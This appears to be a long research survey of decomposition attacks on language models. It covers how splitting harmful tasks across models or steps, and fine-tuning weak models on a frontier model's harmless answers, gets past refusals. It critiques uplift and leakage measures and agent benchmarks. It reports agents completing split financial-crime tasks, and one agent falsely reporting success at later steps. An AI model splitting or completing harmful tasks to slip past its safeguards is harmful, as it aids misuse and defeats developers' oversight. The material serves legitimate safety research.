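GPT-4 could be biased toward pairs of models when it judges the results. Jones and colleagues reply that they did not include GPT-4 among the models they tested, and that in the hacking and tweet experiments the same weak model writes the final text with or without a partner. The second point does not rule out bias, because a weak model that sees Claude's solutions can copy their style as well as their substance, and GPT-4 may give polished code too much credit. The image experiment is better evidence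 that pairing helps, since human judges found large gains there. Running the programs would have shown at least whether the code worked.

The tweet experiment is the least informative about real harm. The researchers call it entirely synthetic. They used GPT-4 to avoid manipulating real people, and they maintain that the set-up matches what an actual adversary might do, apart from the source of the tweets. But the 100 accounts belonged to a Russian disinformation operation, so the targets weren't genuine users. The scores are GPT-4's predictions of what fake accounts would dislike, and they can't show whether the tweets would change anyone's opinion.

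The remaining limitation is that the researchers tried only mild versions of two known jailbreak techniques, with limited success, and didn't search for stronger ones. In the 2024 preprint, they suspected that stronger jailbreaks "would likely" get past the frontier models' refusals on some of the tasks. The version published at ICML in July 2025 has the same results, but in its rewritten discussion Jones and colleagues say only that stronger jailbreaks "may still" do so. They also call the matter "largely irrelevant" to their argument about adversaries of fixed ability.

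This reply supports the claim that combinations can enable misuse, since the pairs succeeded without any harmful answer from the frontier model. It doesn't show how much combinations added to the danger in 2024. If a determined person could have jailbroken Opus, then Opus wasn't safe alone, and jailbreaking it might have worked better than pairing it with Llama 2. Brown and colleagues found that jailbreaks worked better than splitting for some later models but far worse for GPT-5, so the added danger depends on how well a particular model resists jailbreaks.

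Brown and colleagues also criticise earlier work on divided tasks, including this paper, for using tasks that frontier models answer without refusing or that people have to check by hand. The first criticism hardly applies to the code and hacking tasks, since Sonnet and Opus refused nearly all of them, but people did have to check the images by hand. A fairer criticism is that several tasks were too easy, because a 7-billion-parameter model could already do many of them alone.

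All the models in these experiments are now out of date, and several are no longer available. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus on 5 January 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, and Haiku on 20 April, according to its *Model deprecations*. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* gives 12 May 2026 as the shutdown date for DALL-E 3. The version of GPT-4 used as the judge went offline in March, according to a user's reply to OpenAI's *Deprecation notice*. The researchers published their code and data, but anyone repeating the work would need substitutes for many of the frontier models and for the judge.

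Newer models would also change the scores in ways that are hard to predict. A small model downloaded today may be able to write most of these programs on its own. If so, the advantage of pairing it with a frontier model would shrink on these tasks, even if frontier models had become far more useful to a criminal. Measuring that usefulness requires tasks that current weak models still fail.

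## Measuring how much a refusing model adds

Few existing misuse tests contain such tasks. Brown and colleagues tested a range of models on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, using one simple jailbreak template. Most, including some fairly weak models, scored above 80 percent. A frontier model can't add much on a test like this, because a person could get the same answers from a small downloaded model.

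With harder tests, the problem tends to be that frontier models don't refuse them. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9 percent of its questions, so anyone who wanted the answers could just ask. Tests of agents can have the same weakness. GPT-5-mini completed 58.6 percent of the 99 malicious tasks that Kothamasu and colleagues took from an existing test, OpenAgentSafety, and refused only 24.2 percent.

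Brown and colleagues looked for questions that weak models fail and strong models refuse. They found none among difficult mathematics questions and standard jailbreak requests, so they built their own set.

### Uplift as a difference

They define the uplift from a strong model on a set of harmful tasks T as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T).

Uplift is the share of tasks an adversary completes by attacking the strong model, through either a jailbreak or decomposition, minus the share the weak model completes when given them directly. If a pair of models solved 60 of 100 puzzles and the weak model could solve 35 alone, the uplift would be 25 percentage points.

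The weak model's score is the right one to subtract because an adversary who gives up on the strong model still has the weak one. The strong model's score when asked directly is not part of the formula. Uplift can't exceed 100 minus the weak model's score, so tests that are easy for the weak model can't show much uplift.

A usable question therefore has to meet three criteria. Weak models should do no better than guessing on it, strong models with safeguards should refuse it, and a strong model without refusals should be able to answer it. Without the third criterion, a failed attack might only mean that the question was too hard for any of the models.

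### From 4,800 candidates to 50 questions

Brown and colleagues used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, to turn WMDP questions into thousands of more dangerous ones on the same topics. They chose it because it had little safety training on weapons.

They then filtered the questions in three steps. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 had to agree on the answer, which reduced 4,800 candidates to 4,042. Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet had to refuse the question, which left 1,227. Finally, the weak models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral 8x22B, had to answer incorrectly in at least four of five runs. This left 50 biology questions, about 1 percent of the candidates. An appendix gives a higher starting count of 7,500 over three rounds, which would make that percentage lower.

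The final filter removed 96 percent of the questions that Claude had refused. If the weak models had been guessing among four options, between 40 and 63 percent of the questions would have remained, depending on whether the rule applied to each model separately or to both together. So the weak models must have known the answers to most of the questions Claude refused, which makes a refusal by a frontier model poor evidence that the information is hard to get elsewhere.

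To check that the surviving questions measure real ability, the researchers tested ten models that seldom refuse. The models ranked in nearly the same order on these questions as on other tests of biology and general reasoning, with a correlation of 0.94, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was only 0.11 for the biology part of WMDP. The filters would produce some of the 0.94 correlation by themselves, because they keep questions on which strong models agree and weak models fail.

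### Results for seven models

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B as the weak model and each of seven strong models in turn as the target. Every method could call the target up to twelve times per question.

The researchers also tested Qwen after training it to divide questions better, using 700 examples of OpenAI's o3-mini dividing harmless exam questions. One fill-in-the-blank question was whether students working alone at computers are quiet, noisy, happy or sad. o3-mini divided it into six smaller questions, including whether the missing word describes noise or mood, and which of the four words means a low level of sound.

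The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. The jailbreak column gives the best of four methods for each target.

| Target | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition | Decomposition, trained divider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
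| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

In tests by Brown and colleagues, ordinary decomposition beat the best jailbreak only on GPT-5, so their description of decomposition as often stronger than leading jailbreaks overstates how well this version did. With the trained divider, decomposition also won clearly on o3 and narrowly on GPT-4o. Jailbreaks did as well or better on both Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, although the researchers found them easier to detect.

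They also conclude that decomposition helps most against the models that refuse most. GPT-5 fits this pattern well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits it less well, because it refused nearly all direct requests but could still be jailbroken. How much decomposition helps seems to depend more on a model's resistance to jailbreaks than on how often it refuses direct requests.

The paper reports a refusal rate above 90 percent for o3, yet o3 answered 31.3 percent of the questions correctly when asked directly. If refusals count as wrong answers, the two figures can't both come from the same runs.

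The gains were smaller on cybersecurity questions. Brown and colleagues attribute this partly to lower refusal rates, since asking directly already worked more often. They used only 15 cybersecurity questions, so each one changes a score by nearly seven points, and the result is weak evidence about cybersecurity in general.

### Evidence that the strong model's answers matter

To check whether the strong model's answers caused the gain, Brown and colleagues had Mixtral 8x22B divide the biology questions into varying numbers of smaller ones. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of smaller questions when GPT-4.1 answered them, but did not change when Mixtral answered them itself. Mixtral divided the questions and wrote the final answers in both cases, so GPT-4.1's answers must have caused the rise.

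On the biology questions in WMDP, which strong models answer freely, decomposition always did worse than asking the strong model directly. A likely reason is that the weak model has to guess in advance what it will need to know and then draw the conclusion itself.

The Mixtral experiment is a flawed test of safeguards because GPT-4.1 was not really a refusing model. The correct answers were the ones that GPT-4.1 and two other models had agreed on, so a person could have scored close to 100 percent by asking GPT-4.1 the original questions, with no need to split them up. The experiment does show that a strong model's answers can make up for what a weak model doesn't know.

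The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are better evidence about refusals. Claude answered 3 percent of the original questions correctly but was willing to answer 42 percent of the smaller ones. GPT-5 showed a similar gap. Decomposition worked better on targets that answered more of the smaller questions.

Brown and colleagues tested how much jailbreaking the refused subtasks adds to decomposition, using 126 easier questions with Llama 3.1 8B as the strong model and a much smaller Qwen model as the weak one. Decomposition alone scored 84 percent, compared with 40 percent for Llama by itself. Jailbreaking got answers to all the refused subtasks but raised the score only to 87 percent, so the refusals had reduced the adversary's score only slightly on these questions.

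### How large the uplift is

The paper's headline lift of nearly 50 percent matches the 49-point rise in GPT-5's score, from 1.3 to 50.6 percent. But the researchers' formula gives a much smaller uplift, because it subtracts the weak model's score instead of GPT-5's initial score.

Brown and colleagues show Qwen2.5-7B's score when answering directly as a dashed line on a graph, without an exact figure. They describe it as near random guessing, which would be 25 percent with four options. With twelve pieces, Qwen scored 30.4 percent when it divided the questions and answered all the pieces itself, or 30.0 percent with the trained divider. Jones and colleagues used the same comparison, single-model decomposition.

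The table shows the gain in percentage points over each baseline. Each cell gives ordinary decomposition first and the trained divider after it.

| Baseline | GPT-5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model, asked directly | 44.0 / 49.3 | 38.6 / 43.0 |
| Random guessing (25%) | 20.3 / 25.6 | 16.6 / 21.0 |
| Weak model alone, twelve pieces | 14.9 / 20.6 | 11.2 / 16.0 |

GPT-5 therefore adds roughly 20 to 26 points by the formula, and 15 to 21 points over a weak model that works in steps. These gains are still substantial, given that GPT-5 answers almost none of the questions when asked directly.

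The direct scores are so low because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. GPT-5's 1.3 percent is far below the score from picking letters at random. The same rule disadvantages jailbreaks, because a failed jailbreak usually leaves no answer, whereas in decomposition the weak model always picks one. If every failed jailbreak had ended in a refusal and the adversary had then guessed, the best jailbreak score would rise from 18.7 to 39 percent for GPT-5 and from 56.7 to 67.5 percent for o3. Decomposition would still be well ahead on GPT-5, but its lead on o3 would almost disappear.

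Guessing also inflates the scores for decomposition. If Qwen had worked out the answers to 34 percent of the questions with GPT-5's help and guessed the rest, it would have scored about 50 percent. So the pair may have worked out only a third of the answers.

Multiple choice may also help decomposition in a way that is harder to correct for. The weak model had the four options when it divided the question, so it could write a subquestion about each, as a worked example in its instructions did. A person with an open-ended problem has no list of options guaranteed to include the right answer.

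Choosing questions that weak models had failed also affects the result. Some of those failures were bad luck, so the models would do better on a second attempt even without help, and using their scores from the filtering runs as the baseline would be a mistake. The questions also reflect gaps specific to two models' knowledge. Another weak model of similar ability would probably have different gaps and do better alone, which would leave less for GPT-5 to add.

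The answer key is another weak point, because it treats an answer as correct if three models agreed on it. Models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, and GPT-5 may well make it too and be marked correct. Such mistakes may be rare among the 4,042 questions on which the models agreed, but they could be more common in the final 50. The later filters kept only about one in 80 of those questions and favoured ones on which weak models disagreed with the key, so questions with a wrong key would be more likely than others to pass.

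Fifty questions is also a small sample. The paper's margins of error, mostly two or three points, are reasonable for repeated runs on the same questions, but a different set of 50 questions would typically shift a score near 50 percent by about seven points. The uplift for GPT-5 is probably real, though the estimate of its exact size is unreliable. The 11-point gain for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less certain to be real.

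The most important limit on the result is the choice of weak model. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 helped set the answer key, and both are open-weight, so anyone able to run them could already get the answers scored as correct without a frontier model. Brown and colleagues report similar uplift with other leading open-weight models as the weak partner, but a model that helped set the key would score close to 100 percent alone, leaving almost no room for uplift. Models that strong need far more computing power than Qwen2.5-7B, so the measured uplift applies mainly to people who can't run them.

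A developer's service can help with more than accuracy. Brown and colleagues point out that even someone with an identical model may gain from the developer's faster hardware or better tools. If a person's own computer produces one token per second and the developer's produces 100, the person can get much more work done through the developer's service. Their formula would not count this benefit unless the tasks had a time limit.

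### Agents that carry out divided tasks

Most harmful projects take more than answering questions correctly. In June 2026, Kothamasu and colleagues published DecompBench, a set of 253 tasks that require an agent to act inside a simulated company with databases, file storage and code repositories. The tasks cover eight categories of harm, and nearly half involve financial crime or tampering with audit records.

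GPT-4o divided each task into three to nine steps, usually about six. The agent received each step in a new conversation, so only the files and records it had changed carried over from one step to the next. After the last step, the researchers checked the state of the simulated company, for example whether a certain row was in a database. A language model judged quality, such as whether a document looked plausible. An attack counted as successful only if it passed every check.

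The October 2026 version of the paper reports results for seven agents as percentages of tasks. In the last column, a task counts as refused if the agent refused any of its steps.

| Agent | Whole task completed | Whole task refused | Divided task completed | Divided task refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 88.3 | 68.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 90.4 | 68.1 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 92.9 | 64.4 | 9.1 |
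| GLM-5.3 | 2.8 | 89.7 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 93.7 | 48.2 | 16.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 96.4 | 42.7 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 15.7 | 23.9 | 32.0 | 1.8 |

Splitting the tasks made a large difference for every agent that had refused them whole. It made less difference on MT-AgentRisk, an older set of 365 agent tasks, where splitting raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 32.6 to 48.5 percent. GPT-5-mini had refused fewer than half of those tasks when they were whole, so there were fewer refusals for splitting to avoid.

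Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer divided tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini. They refused more often, but refusals explain only about a quarter of Opus 5's failures and a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Kothamasu and colleagues class all other failures as lack of ability, most often mistakes in using the company's software. It would be odd for Opus 5 to be worse at using the software than GPT-5-mini. Part of the explanation may be that an agent that quietly left out a suspicious step would also be classed as lacking ability. The newer models also had only one run each, so their scores are less certain.

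More steps did not consistently help or hurt, unlike in the biology experiment, where more questions meant better answers. In DecompBench, later steps rely on files and records from earlier ones, so a mistake in one can ruin the rest. In one failed task, the agent misread a colleague's reply, passed on the wrong value, and reported success at every later step.

In DecompBench, GPT-4o plans the steps and a single agent carries them all out. Unlike in the setup Jones and colleagues had in mind, no weak model takes over the parts that the agent would refuse. The results show that agents will complete most of these tasks when they see one step at a time, but don't measure how much a frontier model adds to a weak one.

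A rough estimate is still possible. Kothamasu and colleagues gave the undivided tasks to a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed, and it completed none of them. Subtracting that score, as in Brown and colleagues' formula, gives GPT-5-mini an uplift of 68 percentage points. But Llama was not tested on the divided tasks, which may have been easier for it. Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model that rarely refused the steps, completed 32 percent of the divided tasks, and GPT-5-mini adds about 36 points over that.

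Both estimates assume that the adversary has a plan as good as GPT-4o's. GPT-4o is a commercial model with safeguards, yet it divided the harmful tasks when the researchers told it to. If a developer's safeguards blocked such requests, the adversary or a weak model would have to do the planning, and the success rates in DecompBench don't measure how well either would do it.

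## How harmless answers add up to harmful information

The year before the first of these experiments, Glukhov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship* that no filter on single outputs can guarantee safety. The filter they define passes on any output in a set of permitted texts and replaces every other output with a permitted one, such as a refusal. Even a perfect filter guarantees only that each text is permitted on its own. A user of mosaic prompts combines the texts afterwards, so the filter never checks the combined text.

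Any forbidden text can be written as w = S(e₁, …, eₙ), where the e's are permitted pieces and S is the structure that joins them. This is always possible because the pieces can be single letters, and a model that couldn't output letters would be useless. Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his robot stories, where robots that may not harm anyone together poison a person, each performing a step that looks innocent.

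The example of letters also shows a weakness in the argument, because someone who knows which letters to ask for, and in what order, already has the text. Glukhov and colleagues accept this and add that the practical risk has to be judged case by case. They prove that a filter that checks each output separately can't rule out that the outputs are harmful when combined, but not that the user gains anything from the model.

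A guarantee is possible if the developer fixes all permitted inputs and outputs in advance and checks every combination. But the model would then be little more than a large lookup table, and there could be far too many combinations to check.

A separate argument is that no filter can always tell harmful programs from harmless ones by what they do. It relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether the program has a given kind of behaviour. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, and it doesn't show how often a filter would be wrong. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security, using access controls and user monitoring as well as better classifiers.

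### Measuring what an answer gives away

If the danger lies in what a user learns, a developer needs some way to measure it. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, propose one. They contrast two kinds of adversary. Someone using a jailbreak succeeds when the model produces a particular forbidden output. An "inferential adversary" succeeds by becoming more confident in the right answer to a forbidden question, whatever the model's outputs look like. The measure is called impermissible information leakage:

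leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

Here p_before and p_after are the probabilities the adversary assigns to the correct answer before and after reading the model's replies. Like the uplift formula, this formula compares the adversary with and without the model, but it also measures changes in confidence that don't change the adversary's answer.

The logarithm alone would give the same score to a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, because both are ninefold. Multiplying by the final probability makes the first score a hundred times the second. With natural logarithms, the two scores are 1.98 and 0.02. Going from a one-in-four guess to certainty scores 1.39.

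In one case from the paper, a small model assigned a probability of 10 percent to the correct answer and 84 percent to a wrong one. It then sent a larger model a factual question about each of three answer options. After reading the replies, it raised the probability of the correct answer to 98.5 percent. The leakage was 0.985 × log 9.85, or about 2.25.

Now suppose a safeguard keeps the expected leakage from any one answer below a limit ε, whoever is asking. Glukhov and colleagues prove that after k questions

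total leakage ≤ kε + D

where D measures how strongly the replies depend on one another once the correct answer is known. If they don't depend on one another in this sense, D is zero and the total is at most kε. With a limit of 0.1 per answer, the bound reaches 1.4 after fourteen questions, which is as much as it takes to turn a one-in-four guess into certainty. To keep the total below 0.1 over twenty questions, the developer would have to hold each answer to 0.005.

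D can matter more than kε. Suppose the secret is a one-digit locker code, 7. One reply gives a random digit, say 4. Another adds that digit to the code, making 11, and gives only the last digit, 1. Either reply alone fits every possible code equally well, so it leaks nothing and ε is zero. Together they reveal the code, so the entire leak is in D. A developer who limits what each answer leaks therefore can't bound the total without also knowing how the answers depend on one another.

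### Two safe parts and an unsafe whole

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) reduces the problem to three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden. Any system that has both u₁ and u₂ can also do f. A system with only u₁ or only u₂ is safe because it can't do f, but combining the two systems makes f possible.

The example only requires a capability that depends on at least two others together. It assumes nothing about AI, the size of the systems or anyone's intentions. If every capability depended on just one other, two safe systems would stay safe when combined, because the pair could reach nothing that one of them couldn't already reach alone. The publisher with the medieval French book had the same kind of problem.

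This example refutes the general inference that a whole is safe because each part is. It doesn't establish whether a given pair of models combines in this way. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied combinations of permissions for decades.

Spera also examined 900 recorded runs in which AI systems used several tools, and found that 42.6 percent contained a step that depended jointly on two or more others. Such steps seem common in ordinary work, but the runs came from general tests of tool use, so the figure doesn't measure how often they lead to something harmful.

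The rest of the paper calls for some caution. Spera works for a company, Minerva CQ, and the methods are the subject of a provisional patent. Spera also wrongly claims that it is computationally hard (coNP-complete) to check whether a set of capabilities is unsafe but would become safe if it lost any one member. By the paper's own definitions this is easy, because it only requires computing what the whole set can reach, then repeating the calculation with each member left out. The mistake doesn't affect the example with three capabilities.

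### What a guarantee would cost

A developer could limit leakage by withholding answers at random. The preprint of *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) analyses a safeguard that returns the model's answer with probability t and a blank otherwise. To keep leakage within the limit ε, t can be at most ε divided by the leakage from the most revealing answer the model could give.

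If that answer would leak 2 units and the limit is 0.1, users get a reply only 5 percent of the time. Since a blank is useless, the model keeps 5 percent of its usefulness. With a limit of 0.005 per answer, as in the example with twenty questions, users would get a reply only once in 400 times. The safeguard withholds harmless answers at the same rate as revealing ones.

The published paper has a more general result for every safeguard that meets the limit. A legitimate user can learn at most the sum of three quantities from an answer: ε; the part of the user's question that would remain open even if the forbidden answer were known; and whatever an adversary would learn from the reply about permitted conclusions.

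Suppose a model must not reveal how a stage magician's trick works. A costume designer's questions have little to do with the secret, so the second quantity is large and the model can still be helpful. The carpenter who builds the magician's box needs the secret itself, so the second quantity is close to zero and the safeguard lets the model say little.

These losses follow from requiring a guarantee against every adversary in a large class. Deployed safeguards offer much weaker guarantees, and the theorems don't show that a partial defence must lose as much. A developer would also struggle to apply the formulas, which depend on what each adversary already believes.

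### A bound on the risk from better models

Jones and colleagues expected the risk from combined models to grow as models improve. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for a mathematical reason for this growth. They consider a person who asks k permitted questions in separate conversations and combines the answers by a fixed method. The deployed composed risk is the probability that the combined answer is forbidden when the real model answers the questions. The reference composed risk is the same probability for an ideal model that has perfectly learned the patterns in the training data.

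The training data need not contain the harmful result anywhere in full. The reference risk is high if the scattered pieces in the data are enough to reconstruct it. A real model falls short of the ideal by its excess loss, Δ, which measures how much worse it predicts the answers than the ideal model would. The theorem is

|deployed risk − reference risk| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

The proof starts from the fact that excess loss equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The k answers are independent, so their divergences add up to kΔ. Joining the answers can't increase this total, because processing two sources in the same way never makes them easier to tell apart. Finally, by Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between two distributions by at most the square root of half their divergence.

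For five questions and an excess loss of 0.01 per answer, the bound is √(5 × 0.01 / 2), or about 0.16. If the reference risk were 60 percent, the deployed risk would have to lie between 44 and 76 percent.

But developers usually measure loss per token, and an answer has many tokens. An excess loss of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over a 500-token answer, and the bound becomes √(5 × 5 / 2), or about 3.5. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so a bound above 1 rules nothing out. To bring the bound below 1 for answers of that length, the excess loss would have to be below 0.0008 per token. Even for 60-token answers, an excess loss of 0.01 per token gives a bound of 1.22, which is still too high.

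Liao and colleagues don't estimate the excess loss or the reference risk of any real chatbot, so it is unclear whether their theorem constrains one. Under the theorem, a better model's risk must lie closer to the reference risk, which could be higher or lower than the old model's risk, so improving a model could raise or lower its risk. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that risk need not rise with scale. The theorem doesn't cover a person who reads each answer before choosing the next question, because it assumes that all the questions are fixed in advance.

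Researchers tested part of the idea by training small language models from scratch. They extracted the supporting facts from 100 how-to instructions and added only those facts to a body of web text. Wider models, which have more parameters, gave the missing instructions a higher probability. According to the paper's appendix, the models' advantage over comparison models trained on facts from other instructions also grew with width.

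That could mean larger models are better at combining scattered facts. But the facts kept the instructions' quantities and technical terms, so some of the gain may come from familiar wording. The test also measured the probability a model assigned to an existing text, and assigning a high probability to a text is easier than writing it.

### What small models learned from larger ones

The theorems prove that, under certain conditions, permitted answers can combine into something forbidden. Only experiments can show how often this happens and how useful the result is.

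In their preprint, Glukhov and colleagues used 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions from WMDP that a safety classifier had flagged as unsafe. A small model could send a larger one, Llama 3.1 70B, up to six questions in two rounds of three. The same classifier checked these questions and the replies. For comparison, the small model tried PAIR, a jailbreak method in which it kept rewriting a single request. The table gives the average leakage.

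| Small model | Method | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Decomposition | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Mistral 7B | Jailbreak | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Decomposition | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Jailbreak | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Decomposition leaked more in all four comparisons, though the difference for Mistral 7B on chemistry could easily be due to chance. The published version has 744 questions, including 335 on cybersecurity, and uses three small models and four larger ones. Decomposition again leaked more on average.

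The measure is misleading when averaged over many questions, because gains count for more than losses. Suppose the replies raise a small model's confidence in the right answer from 25 to 90 percent on half the questions, and lower it from 90 to 25 percent on the other half. Its average confidence hasn't changed, but its average leakage is about 0.42. A model whose answers merely changed a lot would therefore seem to have learned something. The published paper also reports a success rate, which has the same problem because it counts wrong answers that became right but ignores right answers that became wrong.

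One of the four larger models had gone through "unlearning", a kind of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Its score on WMDP's biology questions had fallen from 82 to 44 percent. Yet Glukhov and colleagues found that decomposition worked about as well against it as against the others. Perhaps the general facts behind the answers survived the unlearning. Or the small models may have benefited from working in steps, and the larger model's replies mattered less than they seemed to. A comparison with single-model decomposition would have helped to settle this, but the paper doesn't report one.

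Many attempts failed because the small model wrote bad questions. Some left out context, for example by asking about a program without including it. Others repeated the original question. Glukhov and colleagues note that a question asking for a single fact may not divide into useful parts.

The experiment also differs from real misuse of a frontier model. All the larger models were open-weight models or modified versions of them, and the researchers had added the filters themselves. The questions counted as forbidden because classifiers flagged them, although the experts behind WMDP hadn't considered them explicitly dangerous.

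### Six hundred harmful aims

Liao and colleagues ran a broader test with 600 harmful aims, 50 in each of 12 areas ranging from biological weapons to exam cheating. The same weak model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with its refusals removed, split each aim into five questions and reworded them neutrally. One of eight other models answered each question separately in one to three sentences. The weak model then combined the answers into a plan for the original aim. The rest of the setup was the same for all eight answering models.

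Four language models judged which of two plans for the same aim would be more practically useful, and a plan won if at least three preferred it. Within both families of open-weight models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, plans built on a larger model's answers generally beat those built on a smaller model's. Liao and colleagues caution that models in a family differ in more than size.

In a second evaluation, the judges scored each plan on its own, from 0 to 1. The table lists these scores next to the percentage of questions each model refused.

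| Answering model | Refused fully | Refused partly | Score of plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.7 | 4.5 | 0.940 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.2 | 4.1 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 0.915 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.2 | 11.2 | 0.950 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.4 | 8.7 | 0.955 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.1 | 5.0 | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8 | 19.2 | 0.980 |

GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, fully refused only 1.8 percent of the questions. It partly refused another 19.2 percent, declining or warning the user but still giving some relevant information. In one case, it declined to help with a false emergency alert, then explained what makes genuine alerts credible. The plans built on its answers scored highest, so its partial refusals don't seem to have hindered the weak model much.

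Full refusals may have mattered more. DeepSeek-Chat fully refused the most questions, and its plans tended to lose to those from four of the open-weight models, including the much smaller Qwen3 8B. If each model's refusals had been spread at random, about 44 percent of DeepSeek-Chat's plans would have lacked at least one answer, compared with 9 percent of GPT-5.2's. The refusals probably clustered on the most harmful aims, which would make both figures lower.

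The question about the alert contained the words "false emergency alert", so the rewording had not hidden the harmful purpose. It is unclear how many of the other questions also revealed a harmful purpose. If many did, the open-weight models' low refusal rates partly reflect weak safeguards, and the test overstates how much a person could learn by asking questions that look harmless.

The judges are another weakness. When they compared plans from GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 32B, at least three of the four agreed on a winner for 81 percent of the aims, compared with the 62.5 percent expected if each had picked at random. A standard measure of agreement, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.07 for this pair of models and at most 0.43 for any other. No human experts checked the plans. Liao and colleagues write that expert review is necessary before the scores can support claims about real harm.

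The separate scores are even less informative. They are higher for plans that are convincing and specific, but a wrong plan can be both, and each judge gave the maximum score in at least 68 percent of cases. They also rank DeepSeek-Chat slightly above Qwen3 8B, the reverse of the direct comparison.

The most serious gap is that the weak model never attempted the aims alone, so nobody can work out how much the answering models added. The "weak" model had 14 billion parameters, which made it larger than four of the eight models it asked for help. Liao and colleagues told it to use only the answers it had received, but that is hard to enforce. Plans built on answers from Qwen3 0.6B, a tiny model, still scored 0.845. Either the weak model supplied much of the content itself, or the judges gave high marks to plans with little substance.

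## Training a weak model on a frontier model's harmless answers

In the experiments described so far, the weak model received the frontier model's answers while working on the harmful task. Kaunismaa and colleagues instead asked the frontier model harmless questions from a field close to the harmful one and used the answers to fine-tune an open-weight model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a fairly small set of examples. The fine-tuned model then attempted the harmful tasks alone.

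Suppose a strong model writes excellent cake recipes but refuses to write one for carrot cake. A weak model is willing, but it gets the quantities and oven temperatures wrong. Someone could train the weak model on the strong model's recipes for hundreds of other cakes. Those recipes show how much flour a cake needs and how long a cake in a deep tin takes to bake, so the weak model's carrot cake recipe may improve.

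Kaunismaa and colleagues tested this in hazardous chemistry, on eight tasks that a safeguarded model should refuse. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they mainly used its models. They presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

In this version, the frontier developer receives only harmless questions, before anyone attempts the harmful task. Closing the user's account afterwards achieves little, because the trained model runs without the developer's service and the user can copy it freely. But training takes computing power and some skill, while splitting a task by hand takes two requests.

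Training one model on another's answers is a form of distillation. Developers usually use it to give a small, cheap model as much of a large model's general ability as possible, and the reported campaigns to copy rivals' models have the same aim. Both developers and copiers can collect answers to the kinds of question that the small model will face later. The frontier model refuses a misuser's harmful questions, so the misuser has to train the weak model on answers to harmless ones and rely on what carries over. Kaunismaa and colleagues call the result a "distilled" open model, but it only has to improve in one field, and it still answers questions that the frontier model refuses.

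### Performance gap recovered

The main measure in the paper is the performance gap recovered, the share of the gap between the weak and the strong model that training closes:

gap recovered = (m(F) − m(W)) / (m(S) − m(W))

Here m is a model's score, W is the weak model before training, F is the same model after training, and S is the strong model without its refusals. Suppose a judge scores carrot cake recipes out of 10. The weak model scores 2 before training and 4 after, and the strong model scores 7. Training has recovered (4 − 2) / (7 − 2), or 40 percent, of the gap.

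This doesn't mean that 40 percent of the recipes work. The figure also depends on which strong model is used for comparison. Against a better model that scores 9, the same improvement would be 2 / 7, or 29 percent. The result is negative if training makes the weak model worse, and above 100 percent if the trained model overtakes the strong one.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits the measure to Burns and colleagues (2023). They trained in the opposite direction, using a weak model's labels to train a strong model, and measured how much of the strong model's potential this brought out.

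Kaunismaa and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the strong model and jailbroke it to see what it could do without refusals. They averaged the share of the gap recovered on each task. A task with a small gap can distort the average, because a half-point gain counts as full recovery when the gap is half a point. They therefore excluded any task on which Claude's lead was less than about four times its standard error. This removes gaps that could be due to chance, but small gaps that are measured precisely can still distort the average.

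### What the harmless answers added

The researchers started with four open-weight models that others had already modified to stop them refusing. The table shows results for one of them, Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training material | Gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered |
|---|---|
| Chemistry textbooks | −4.6% |
| The same textbooks as questions and answers | −1.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harmless answers | 38.8% |
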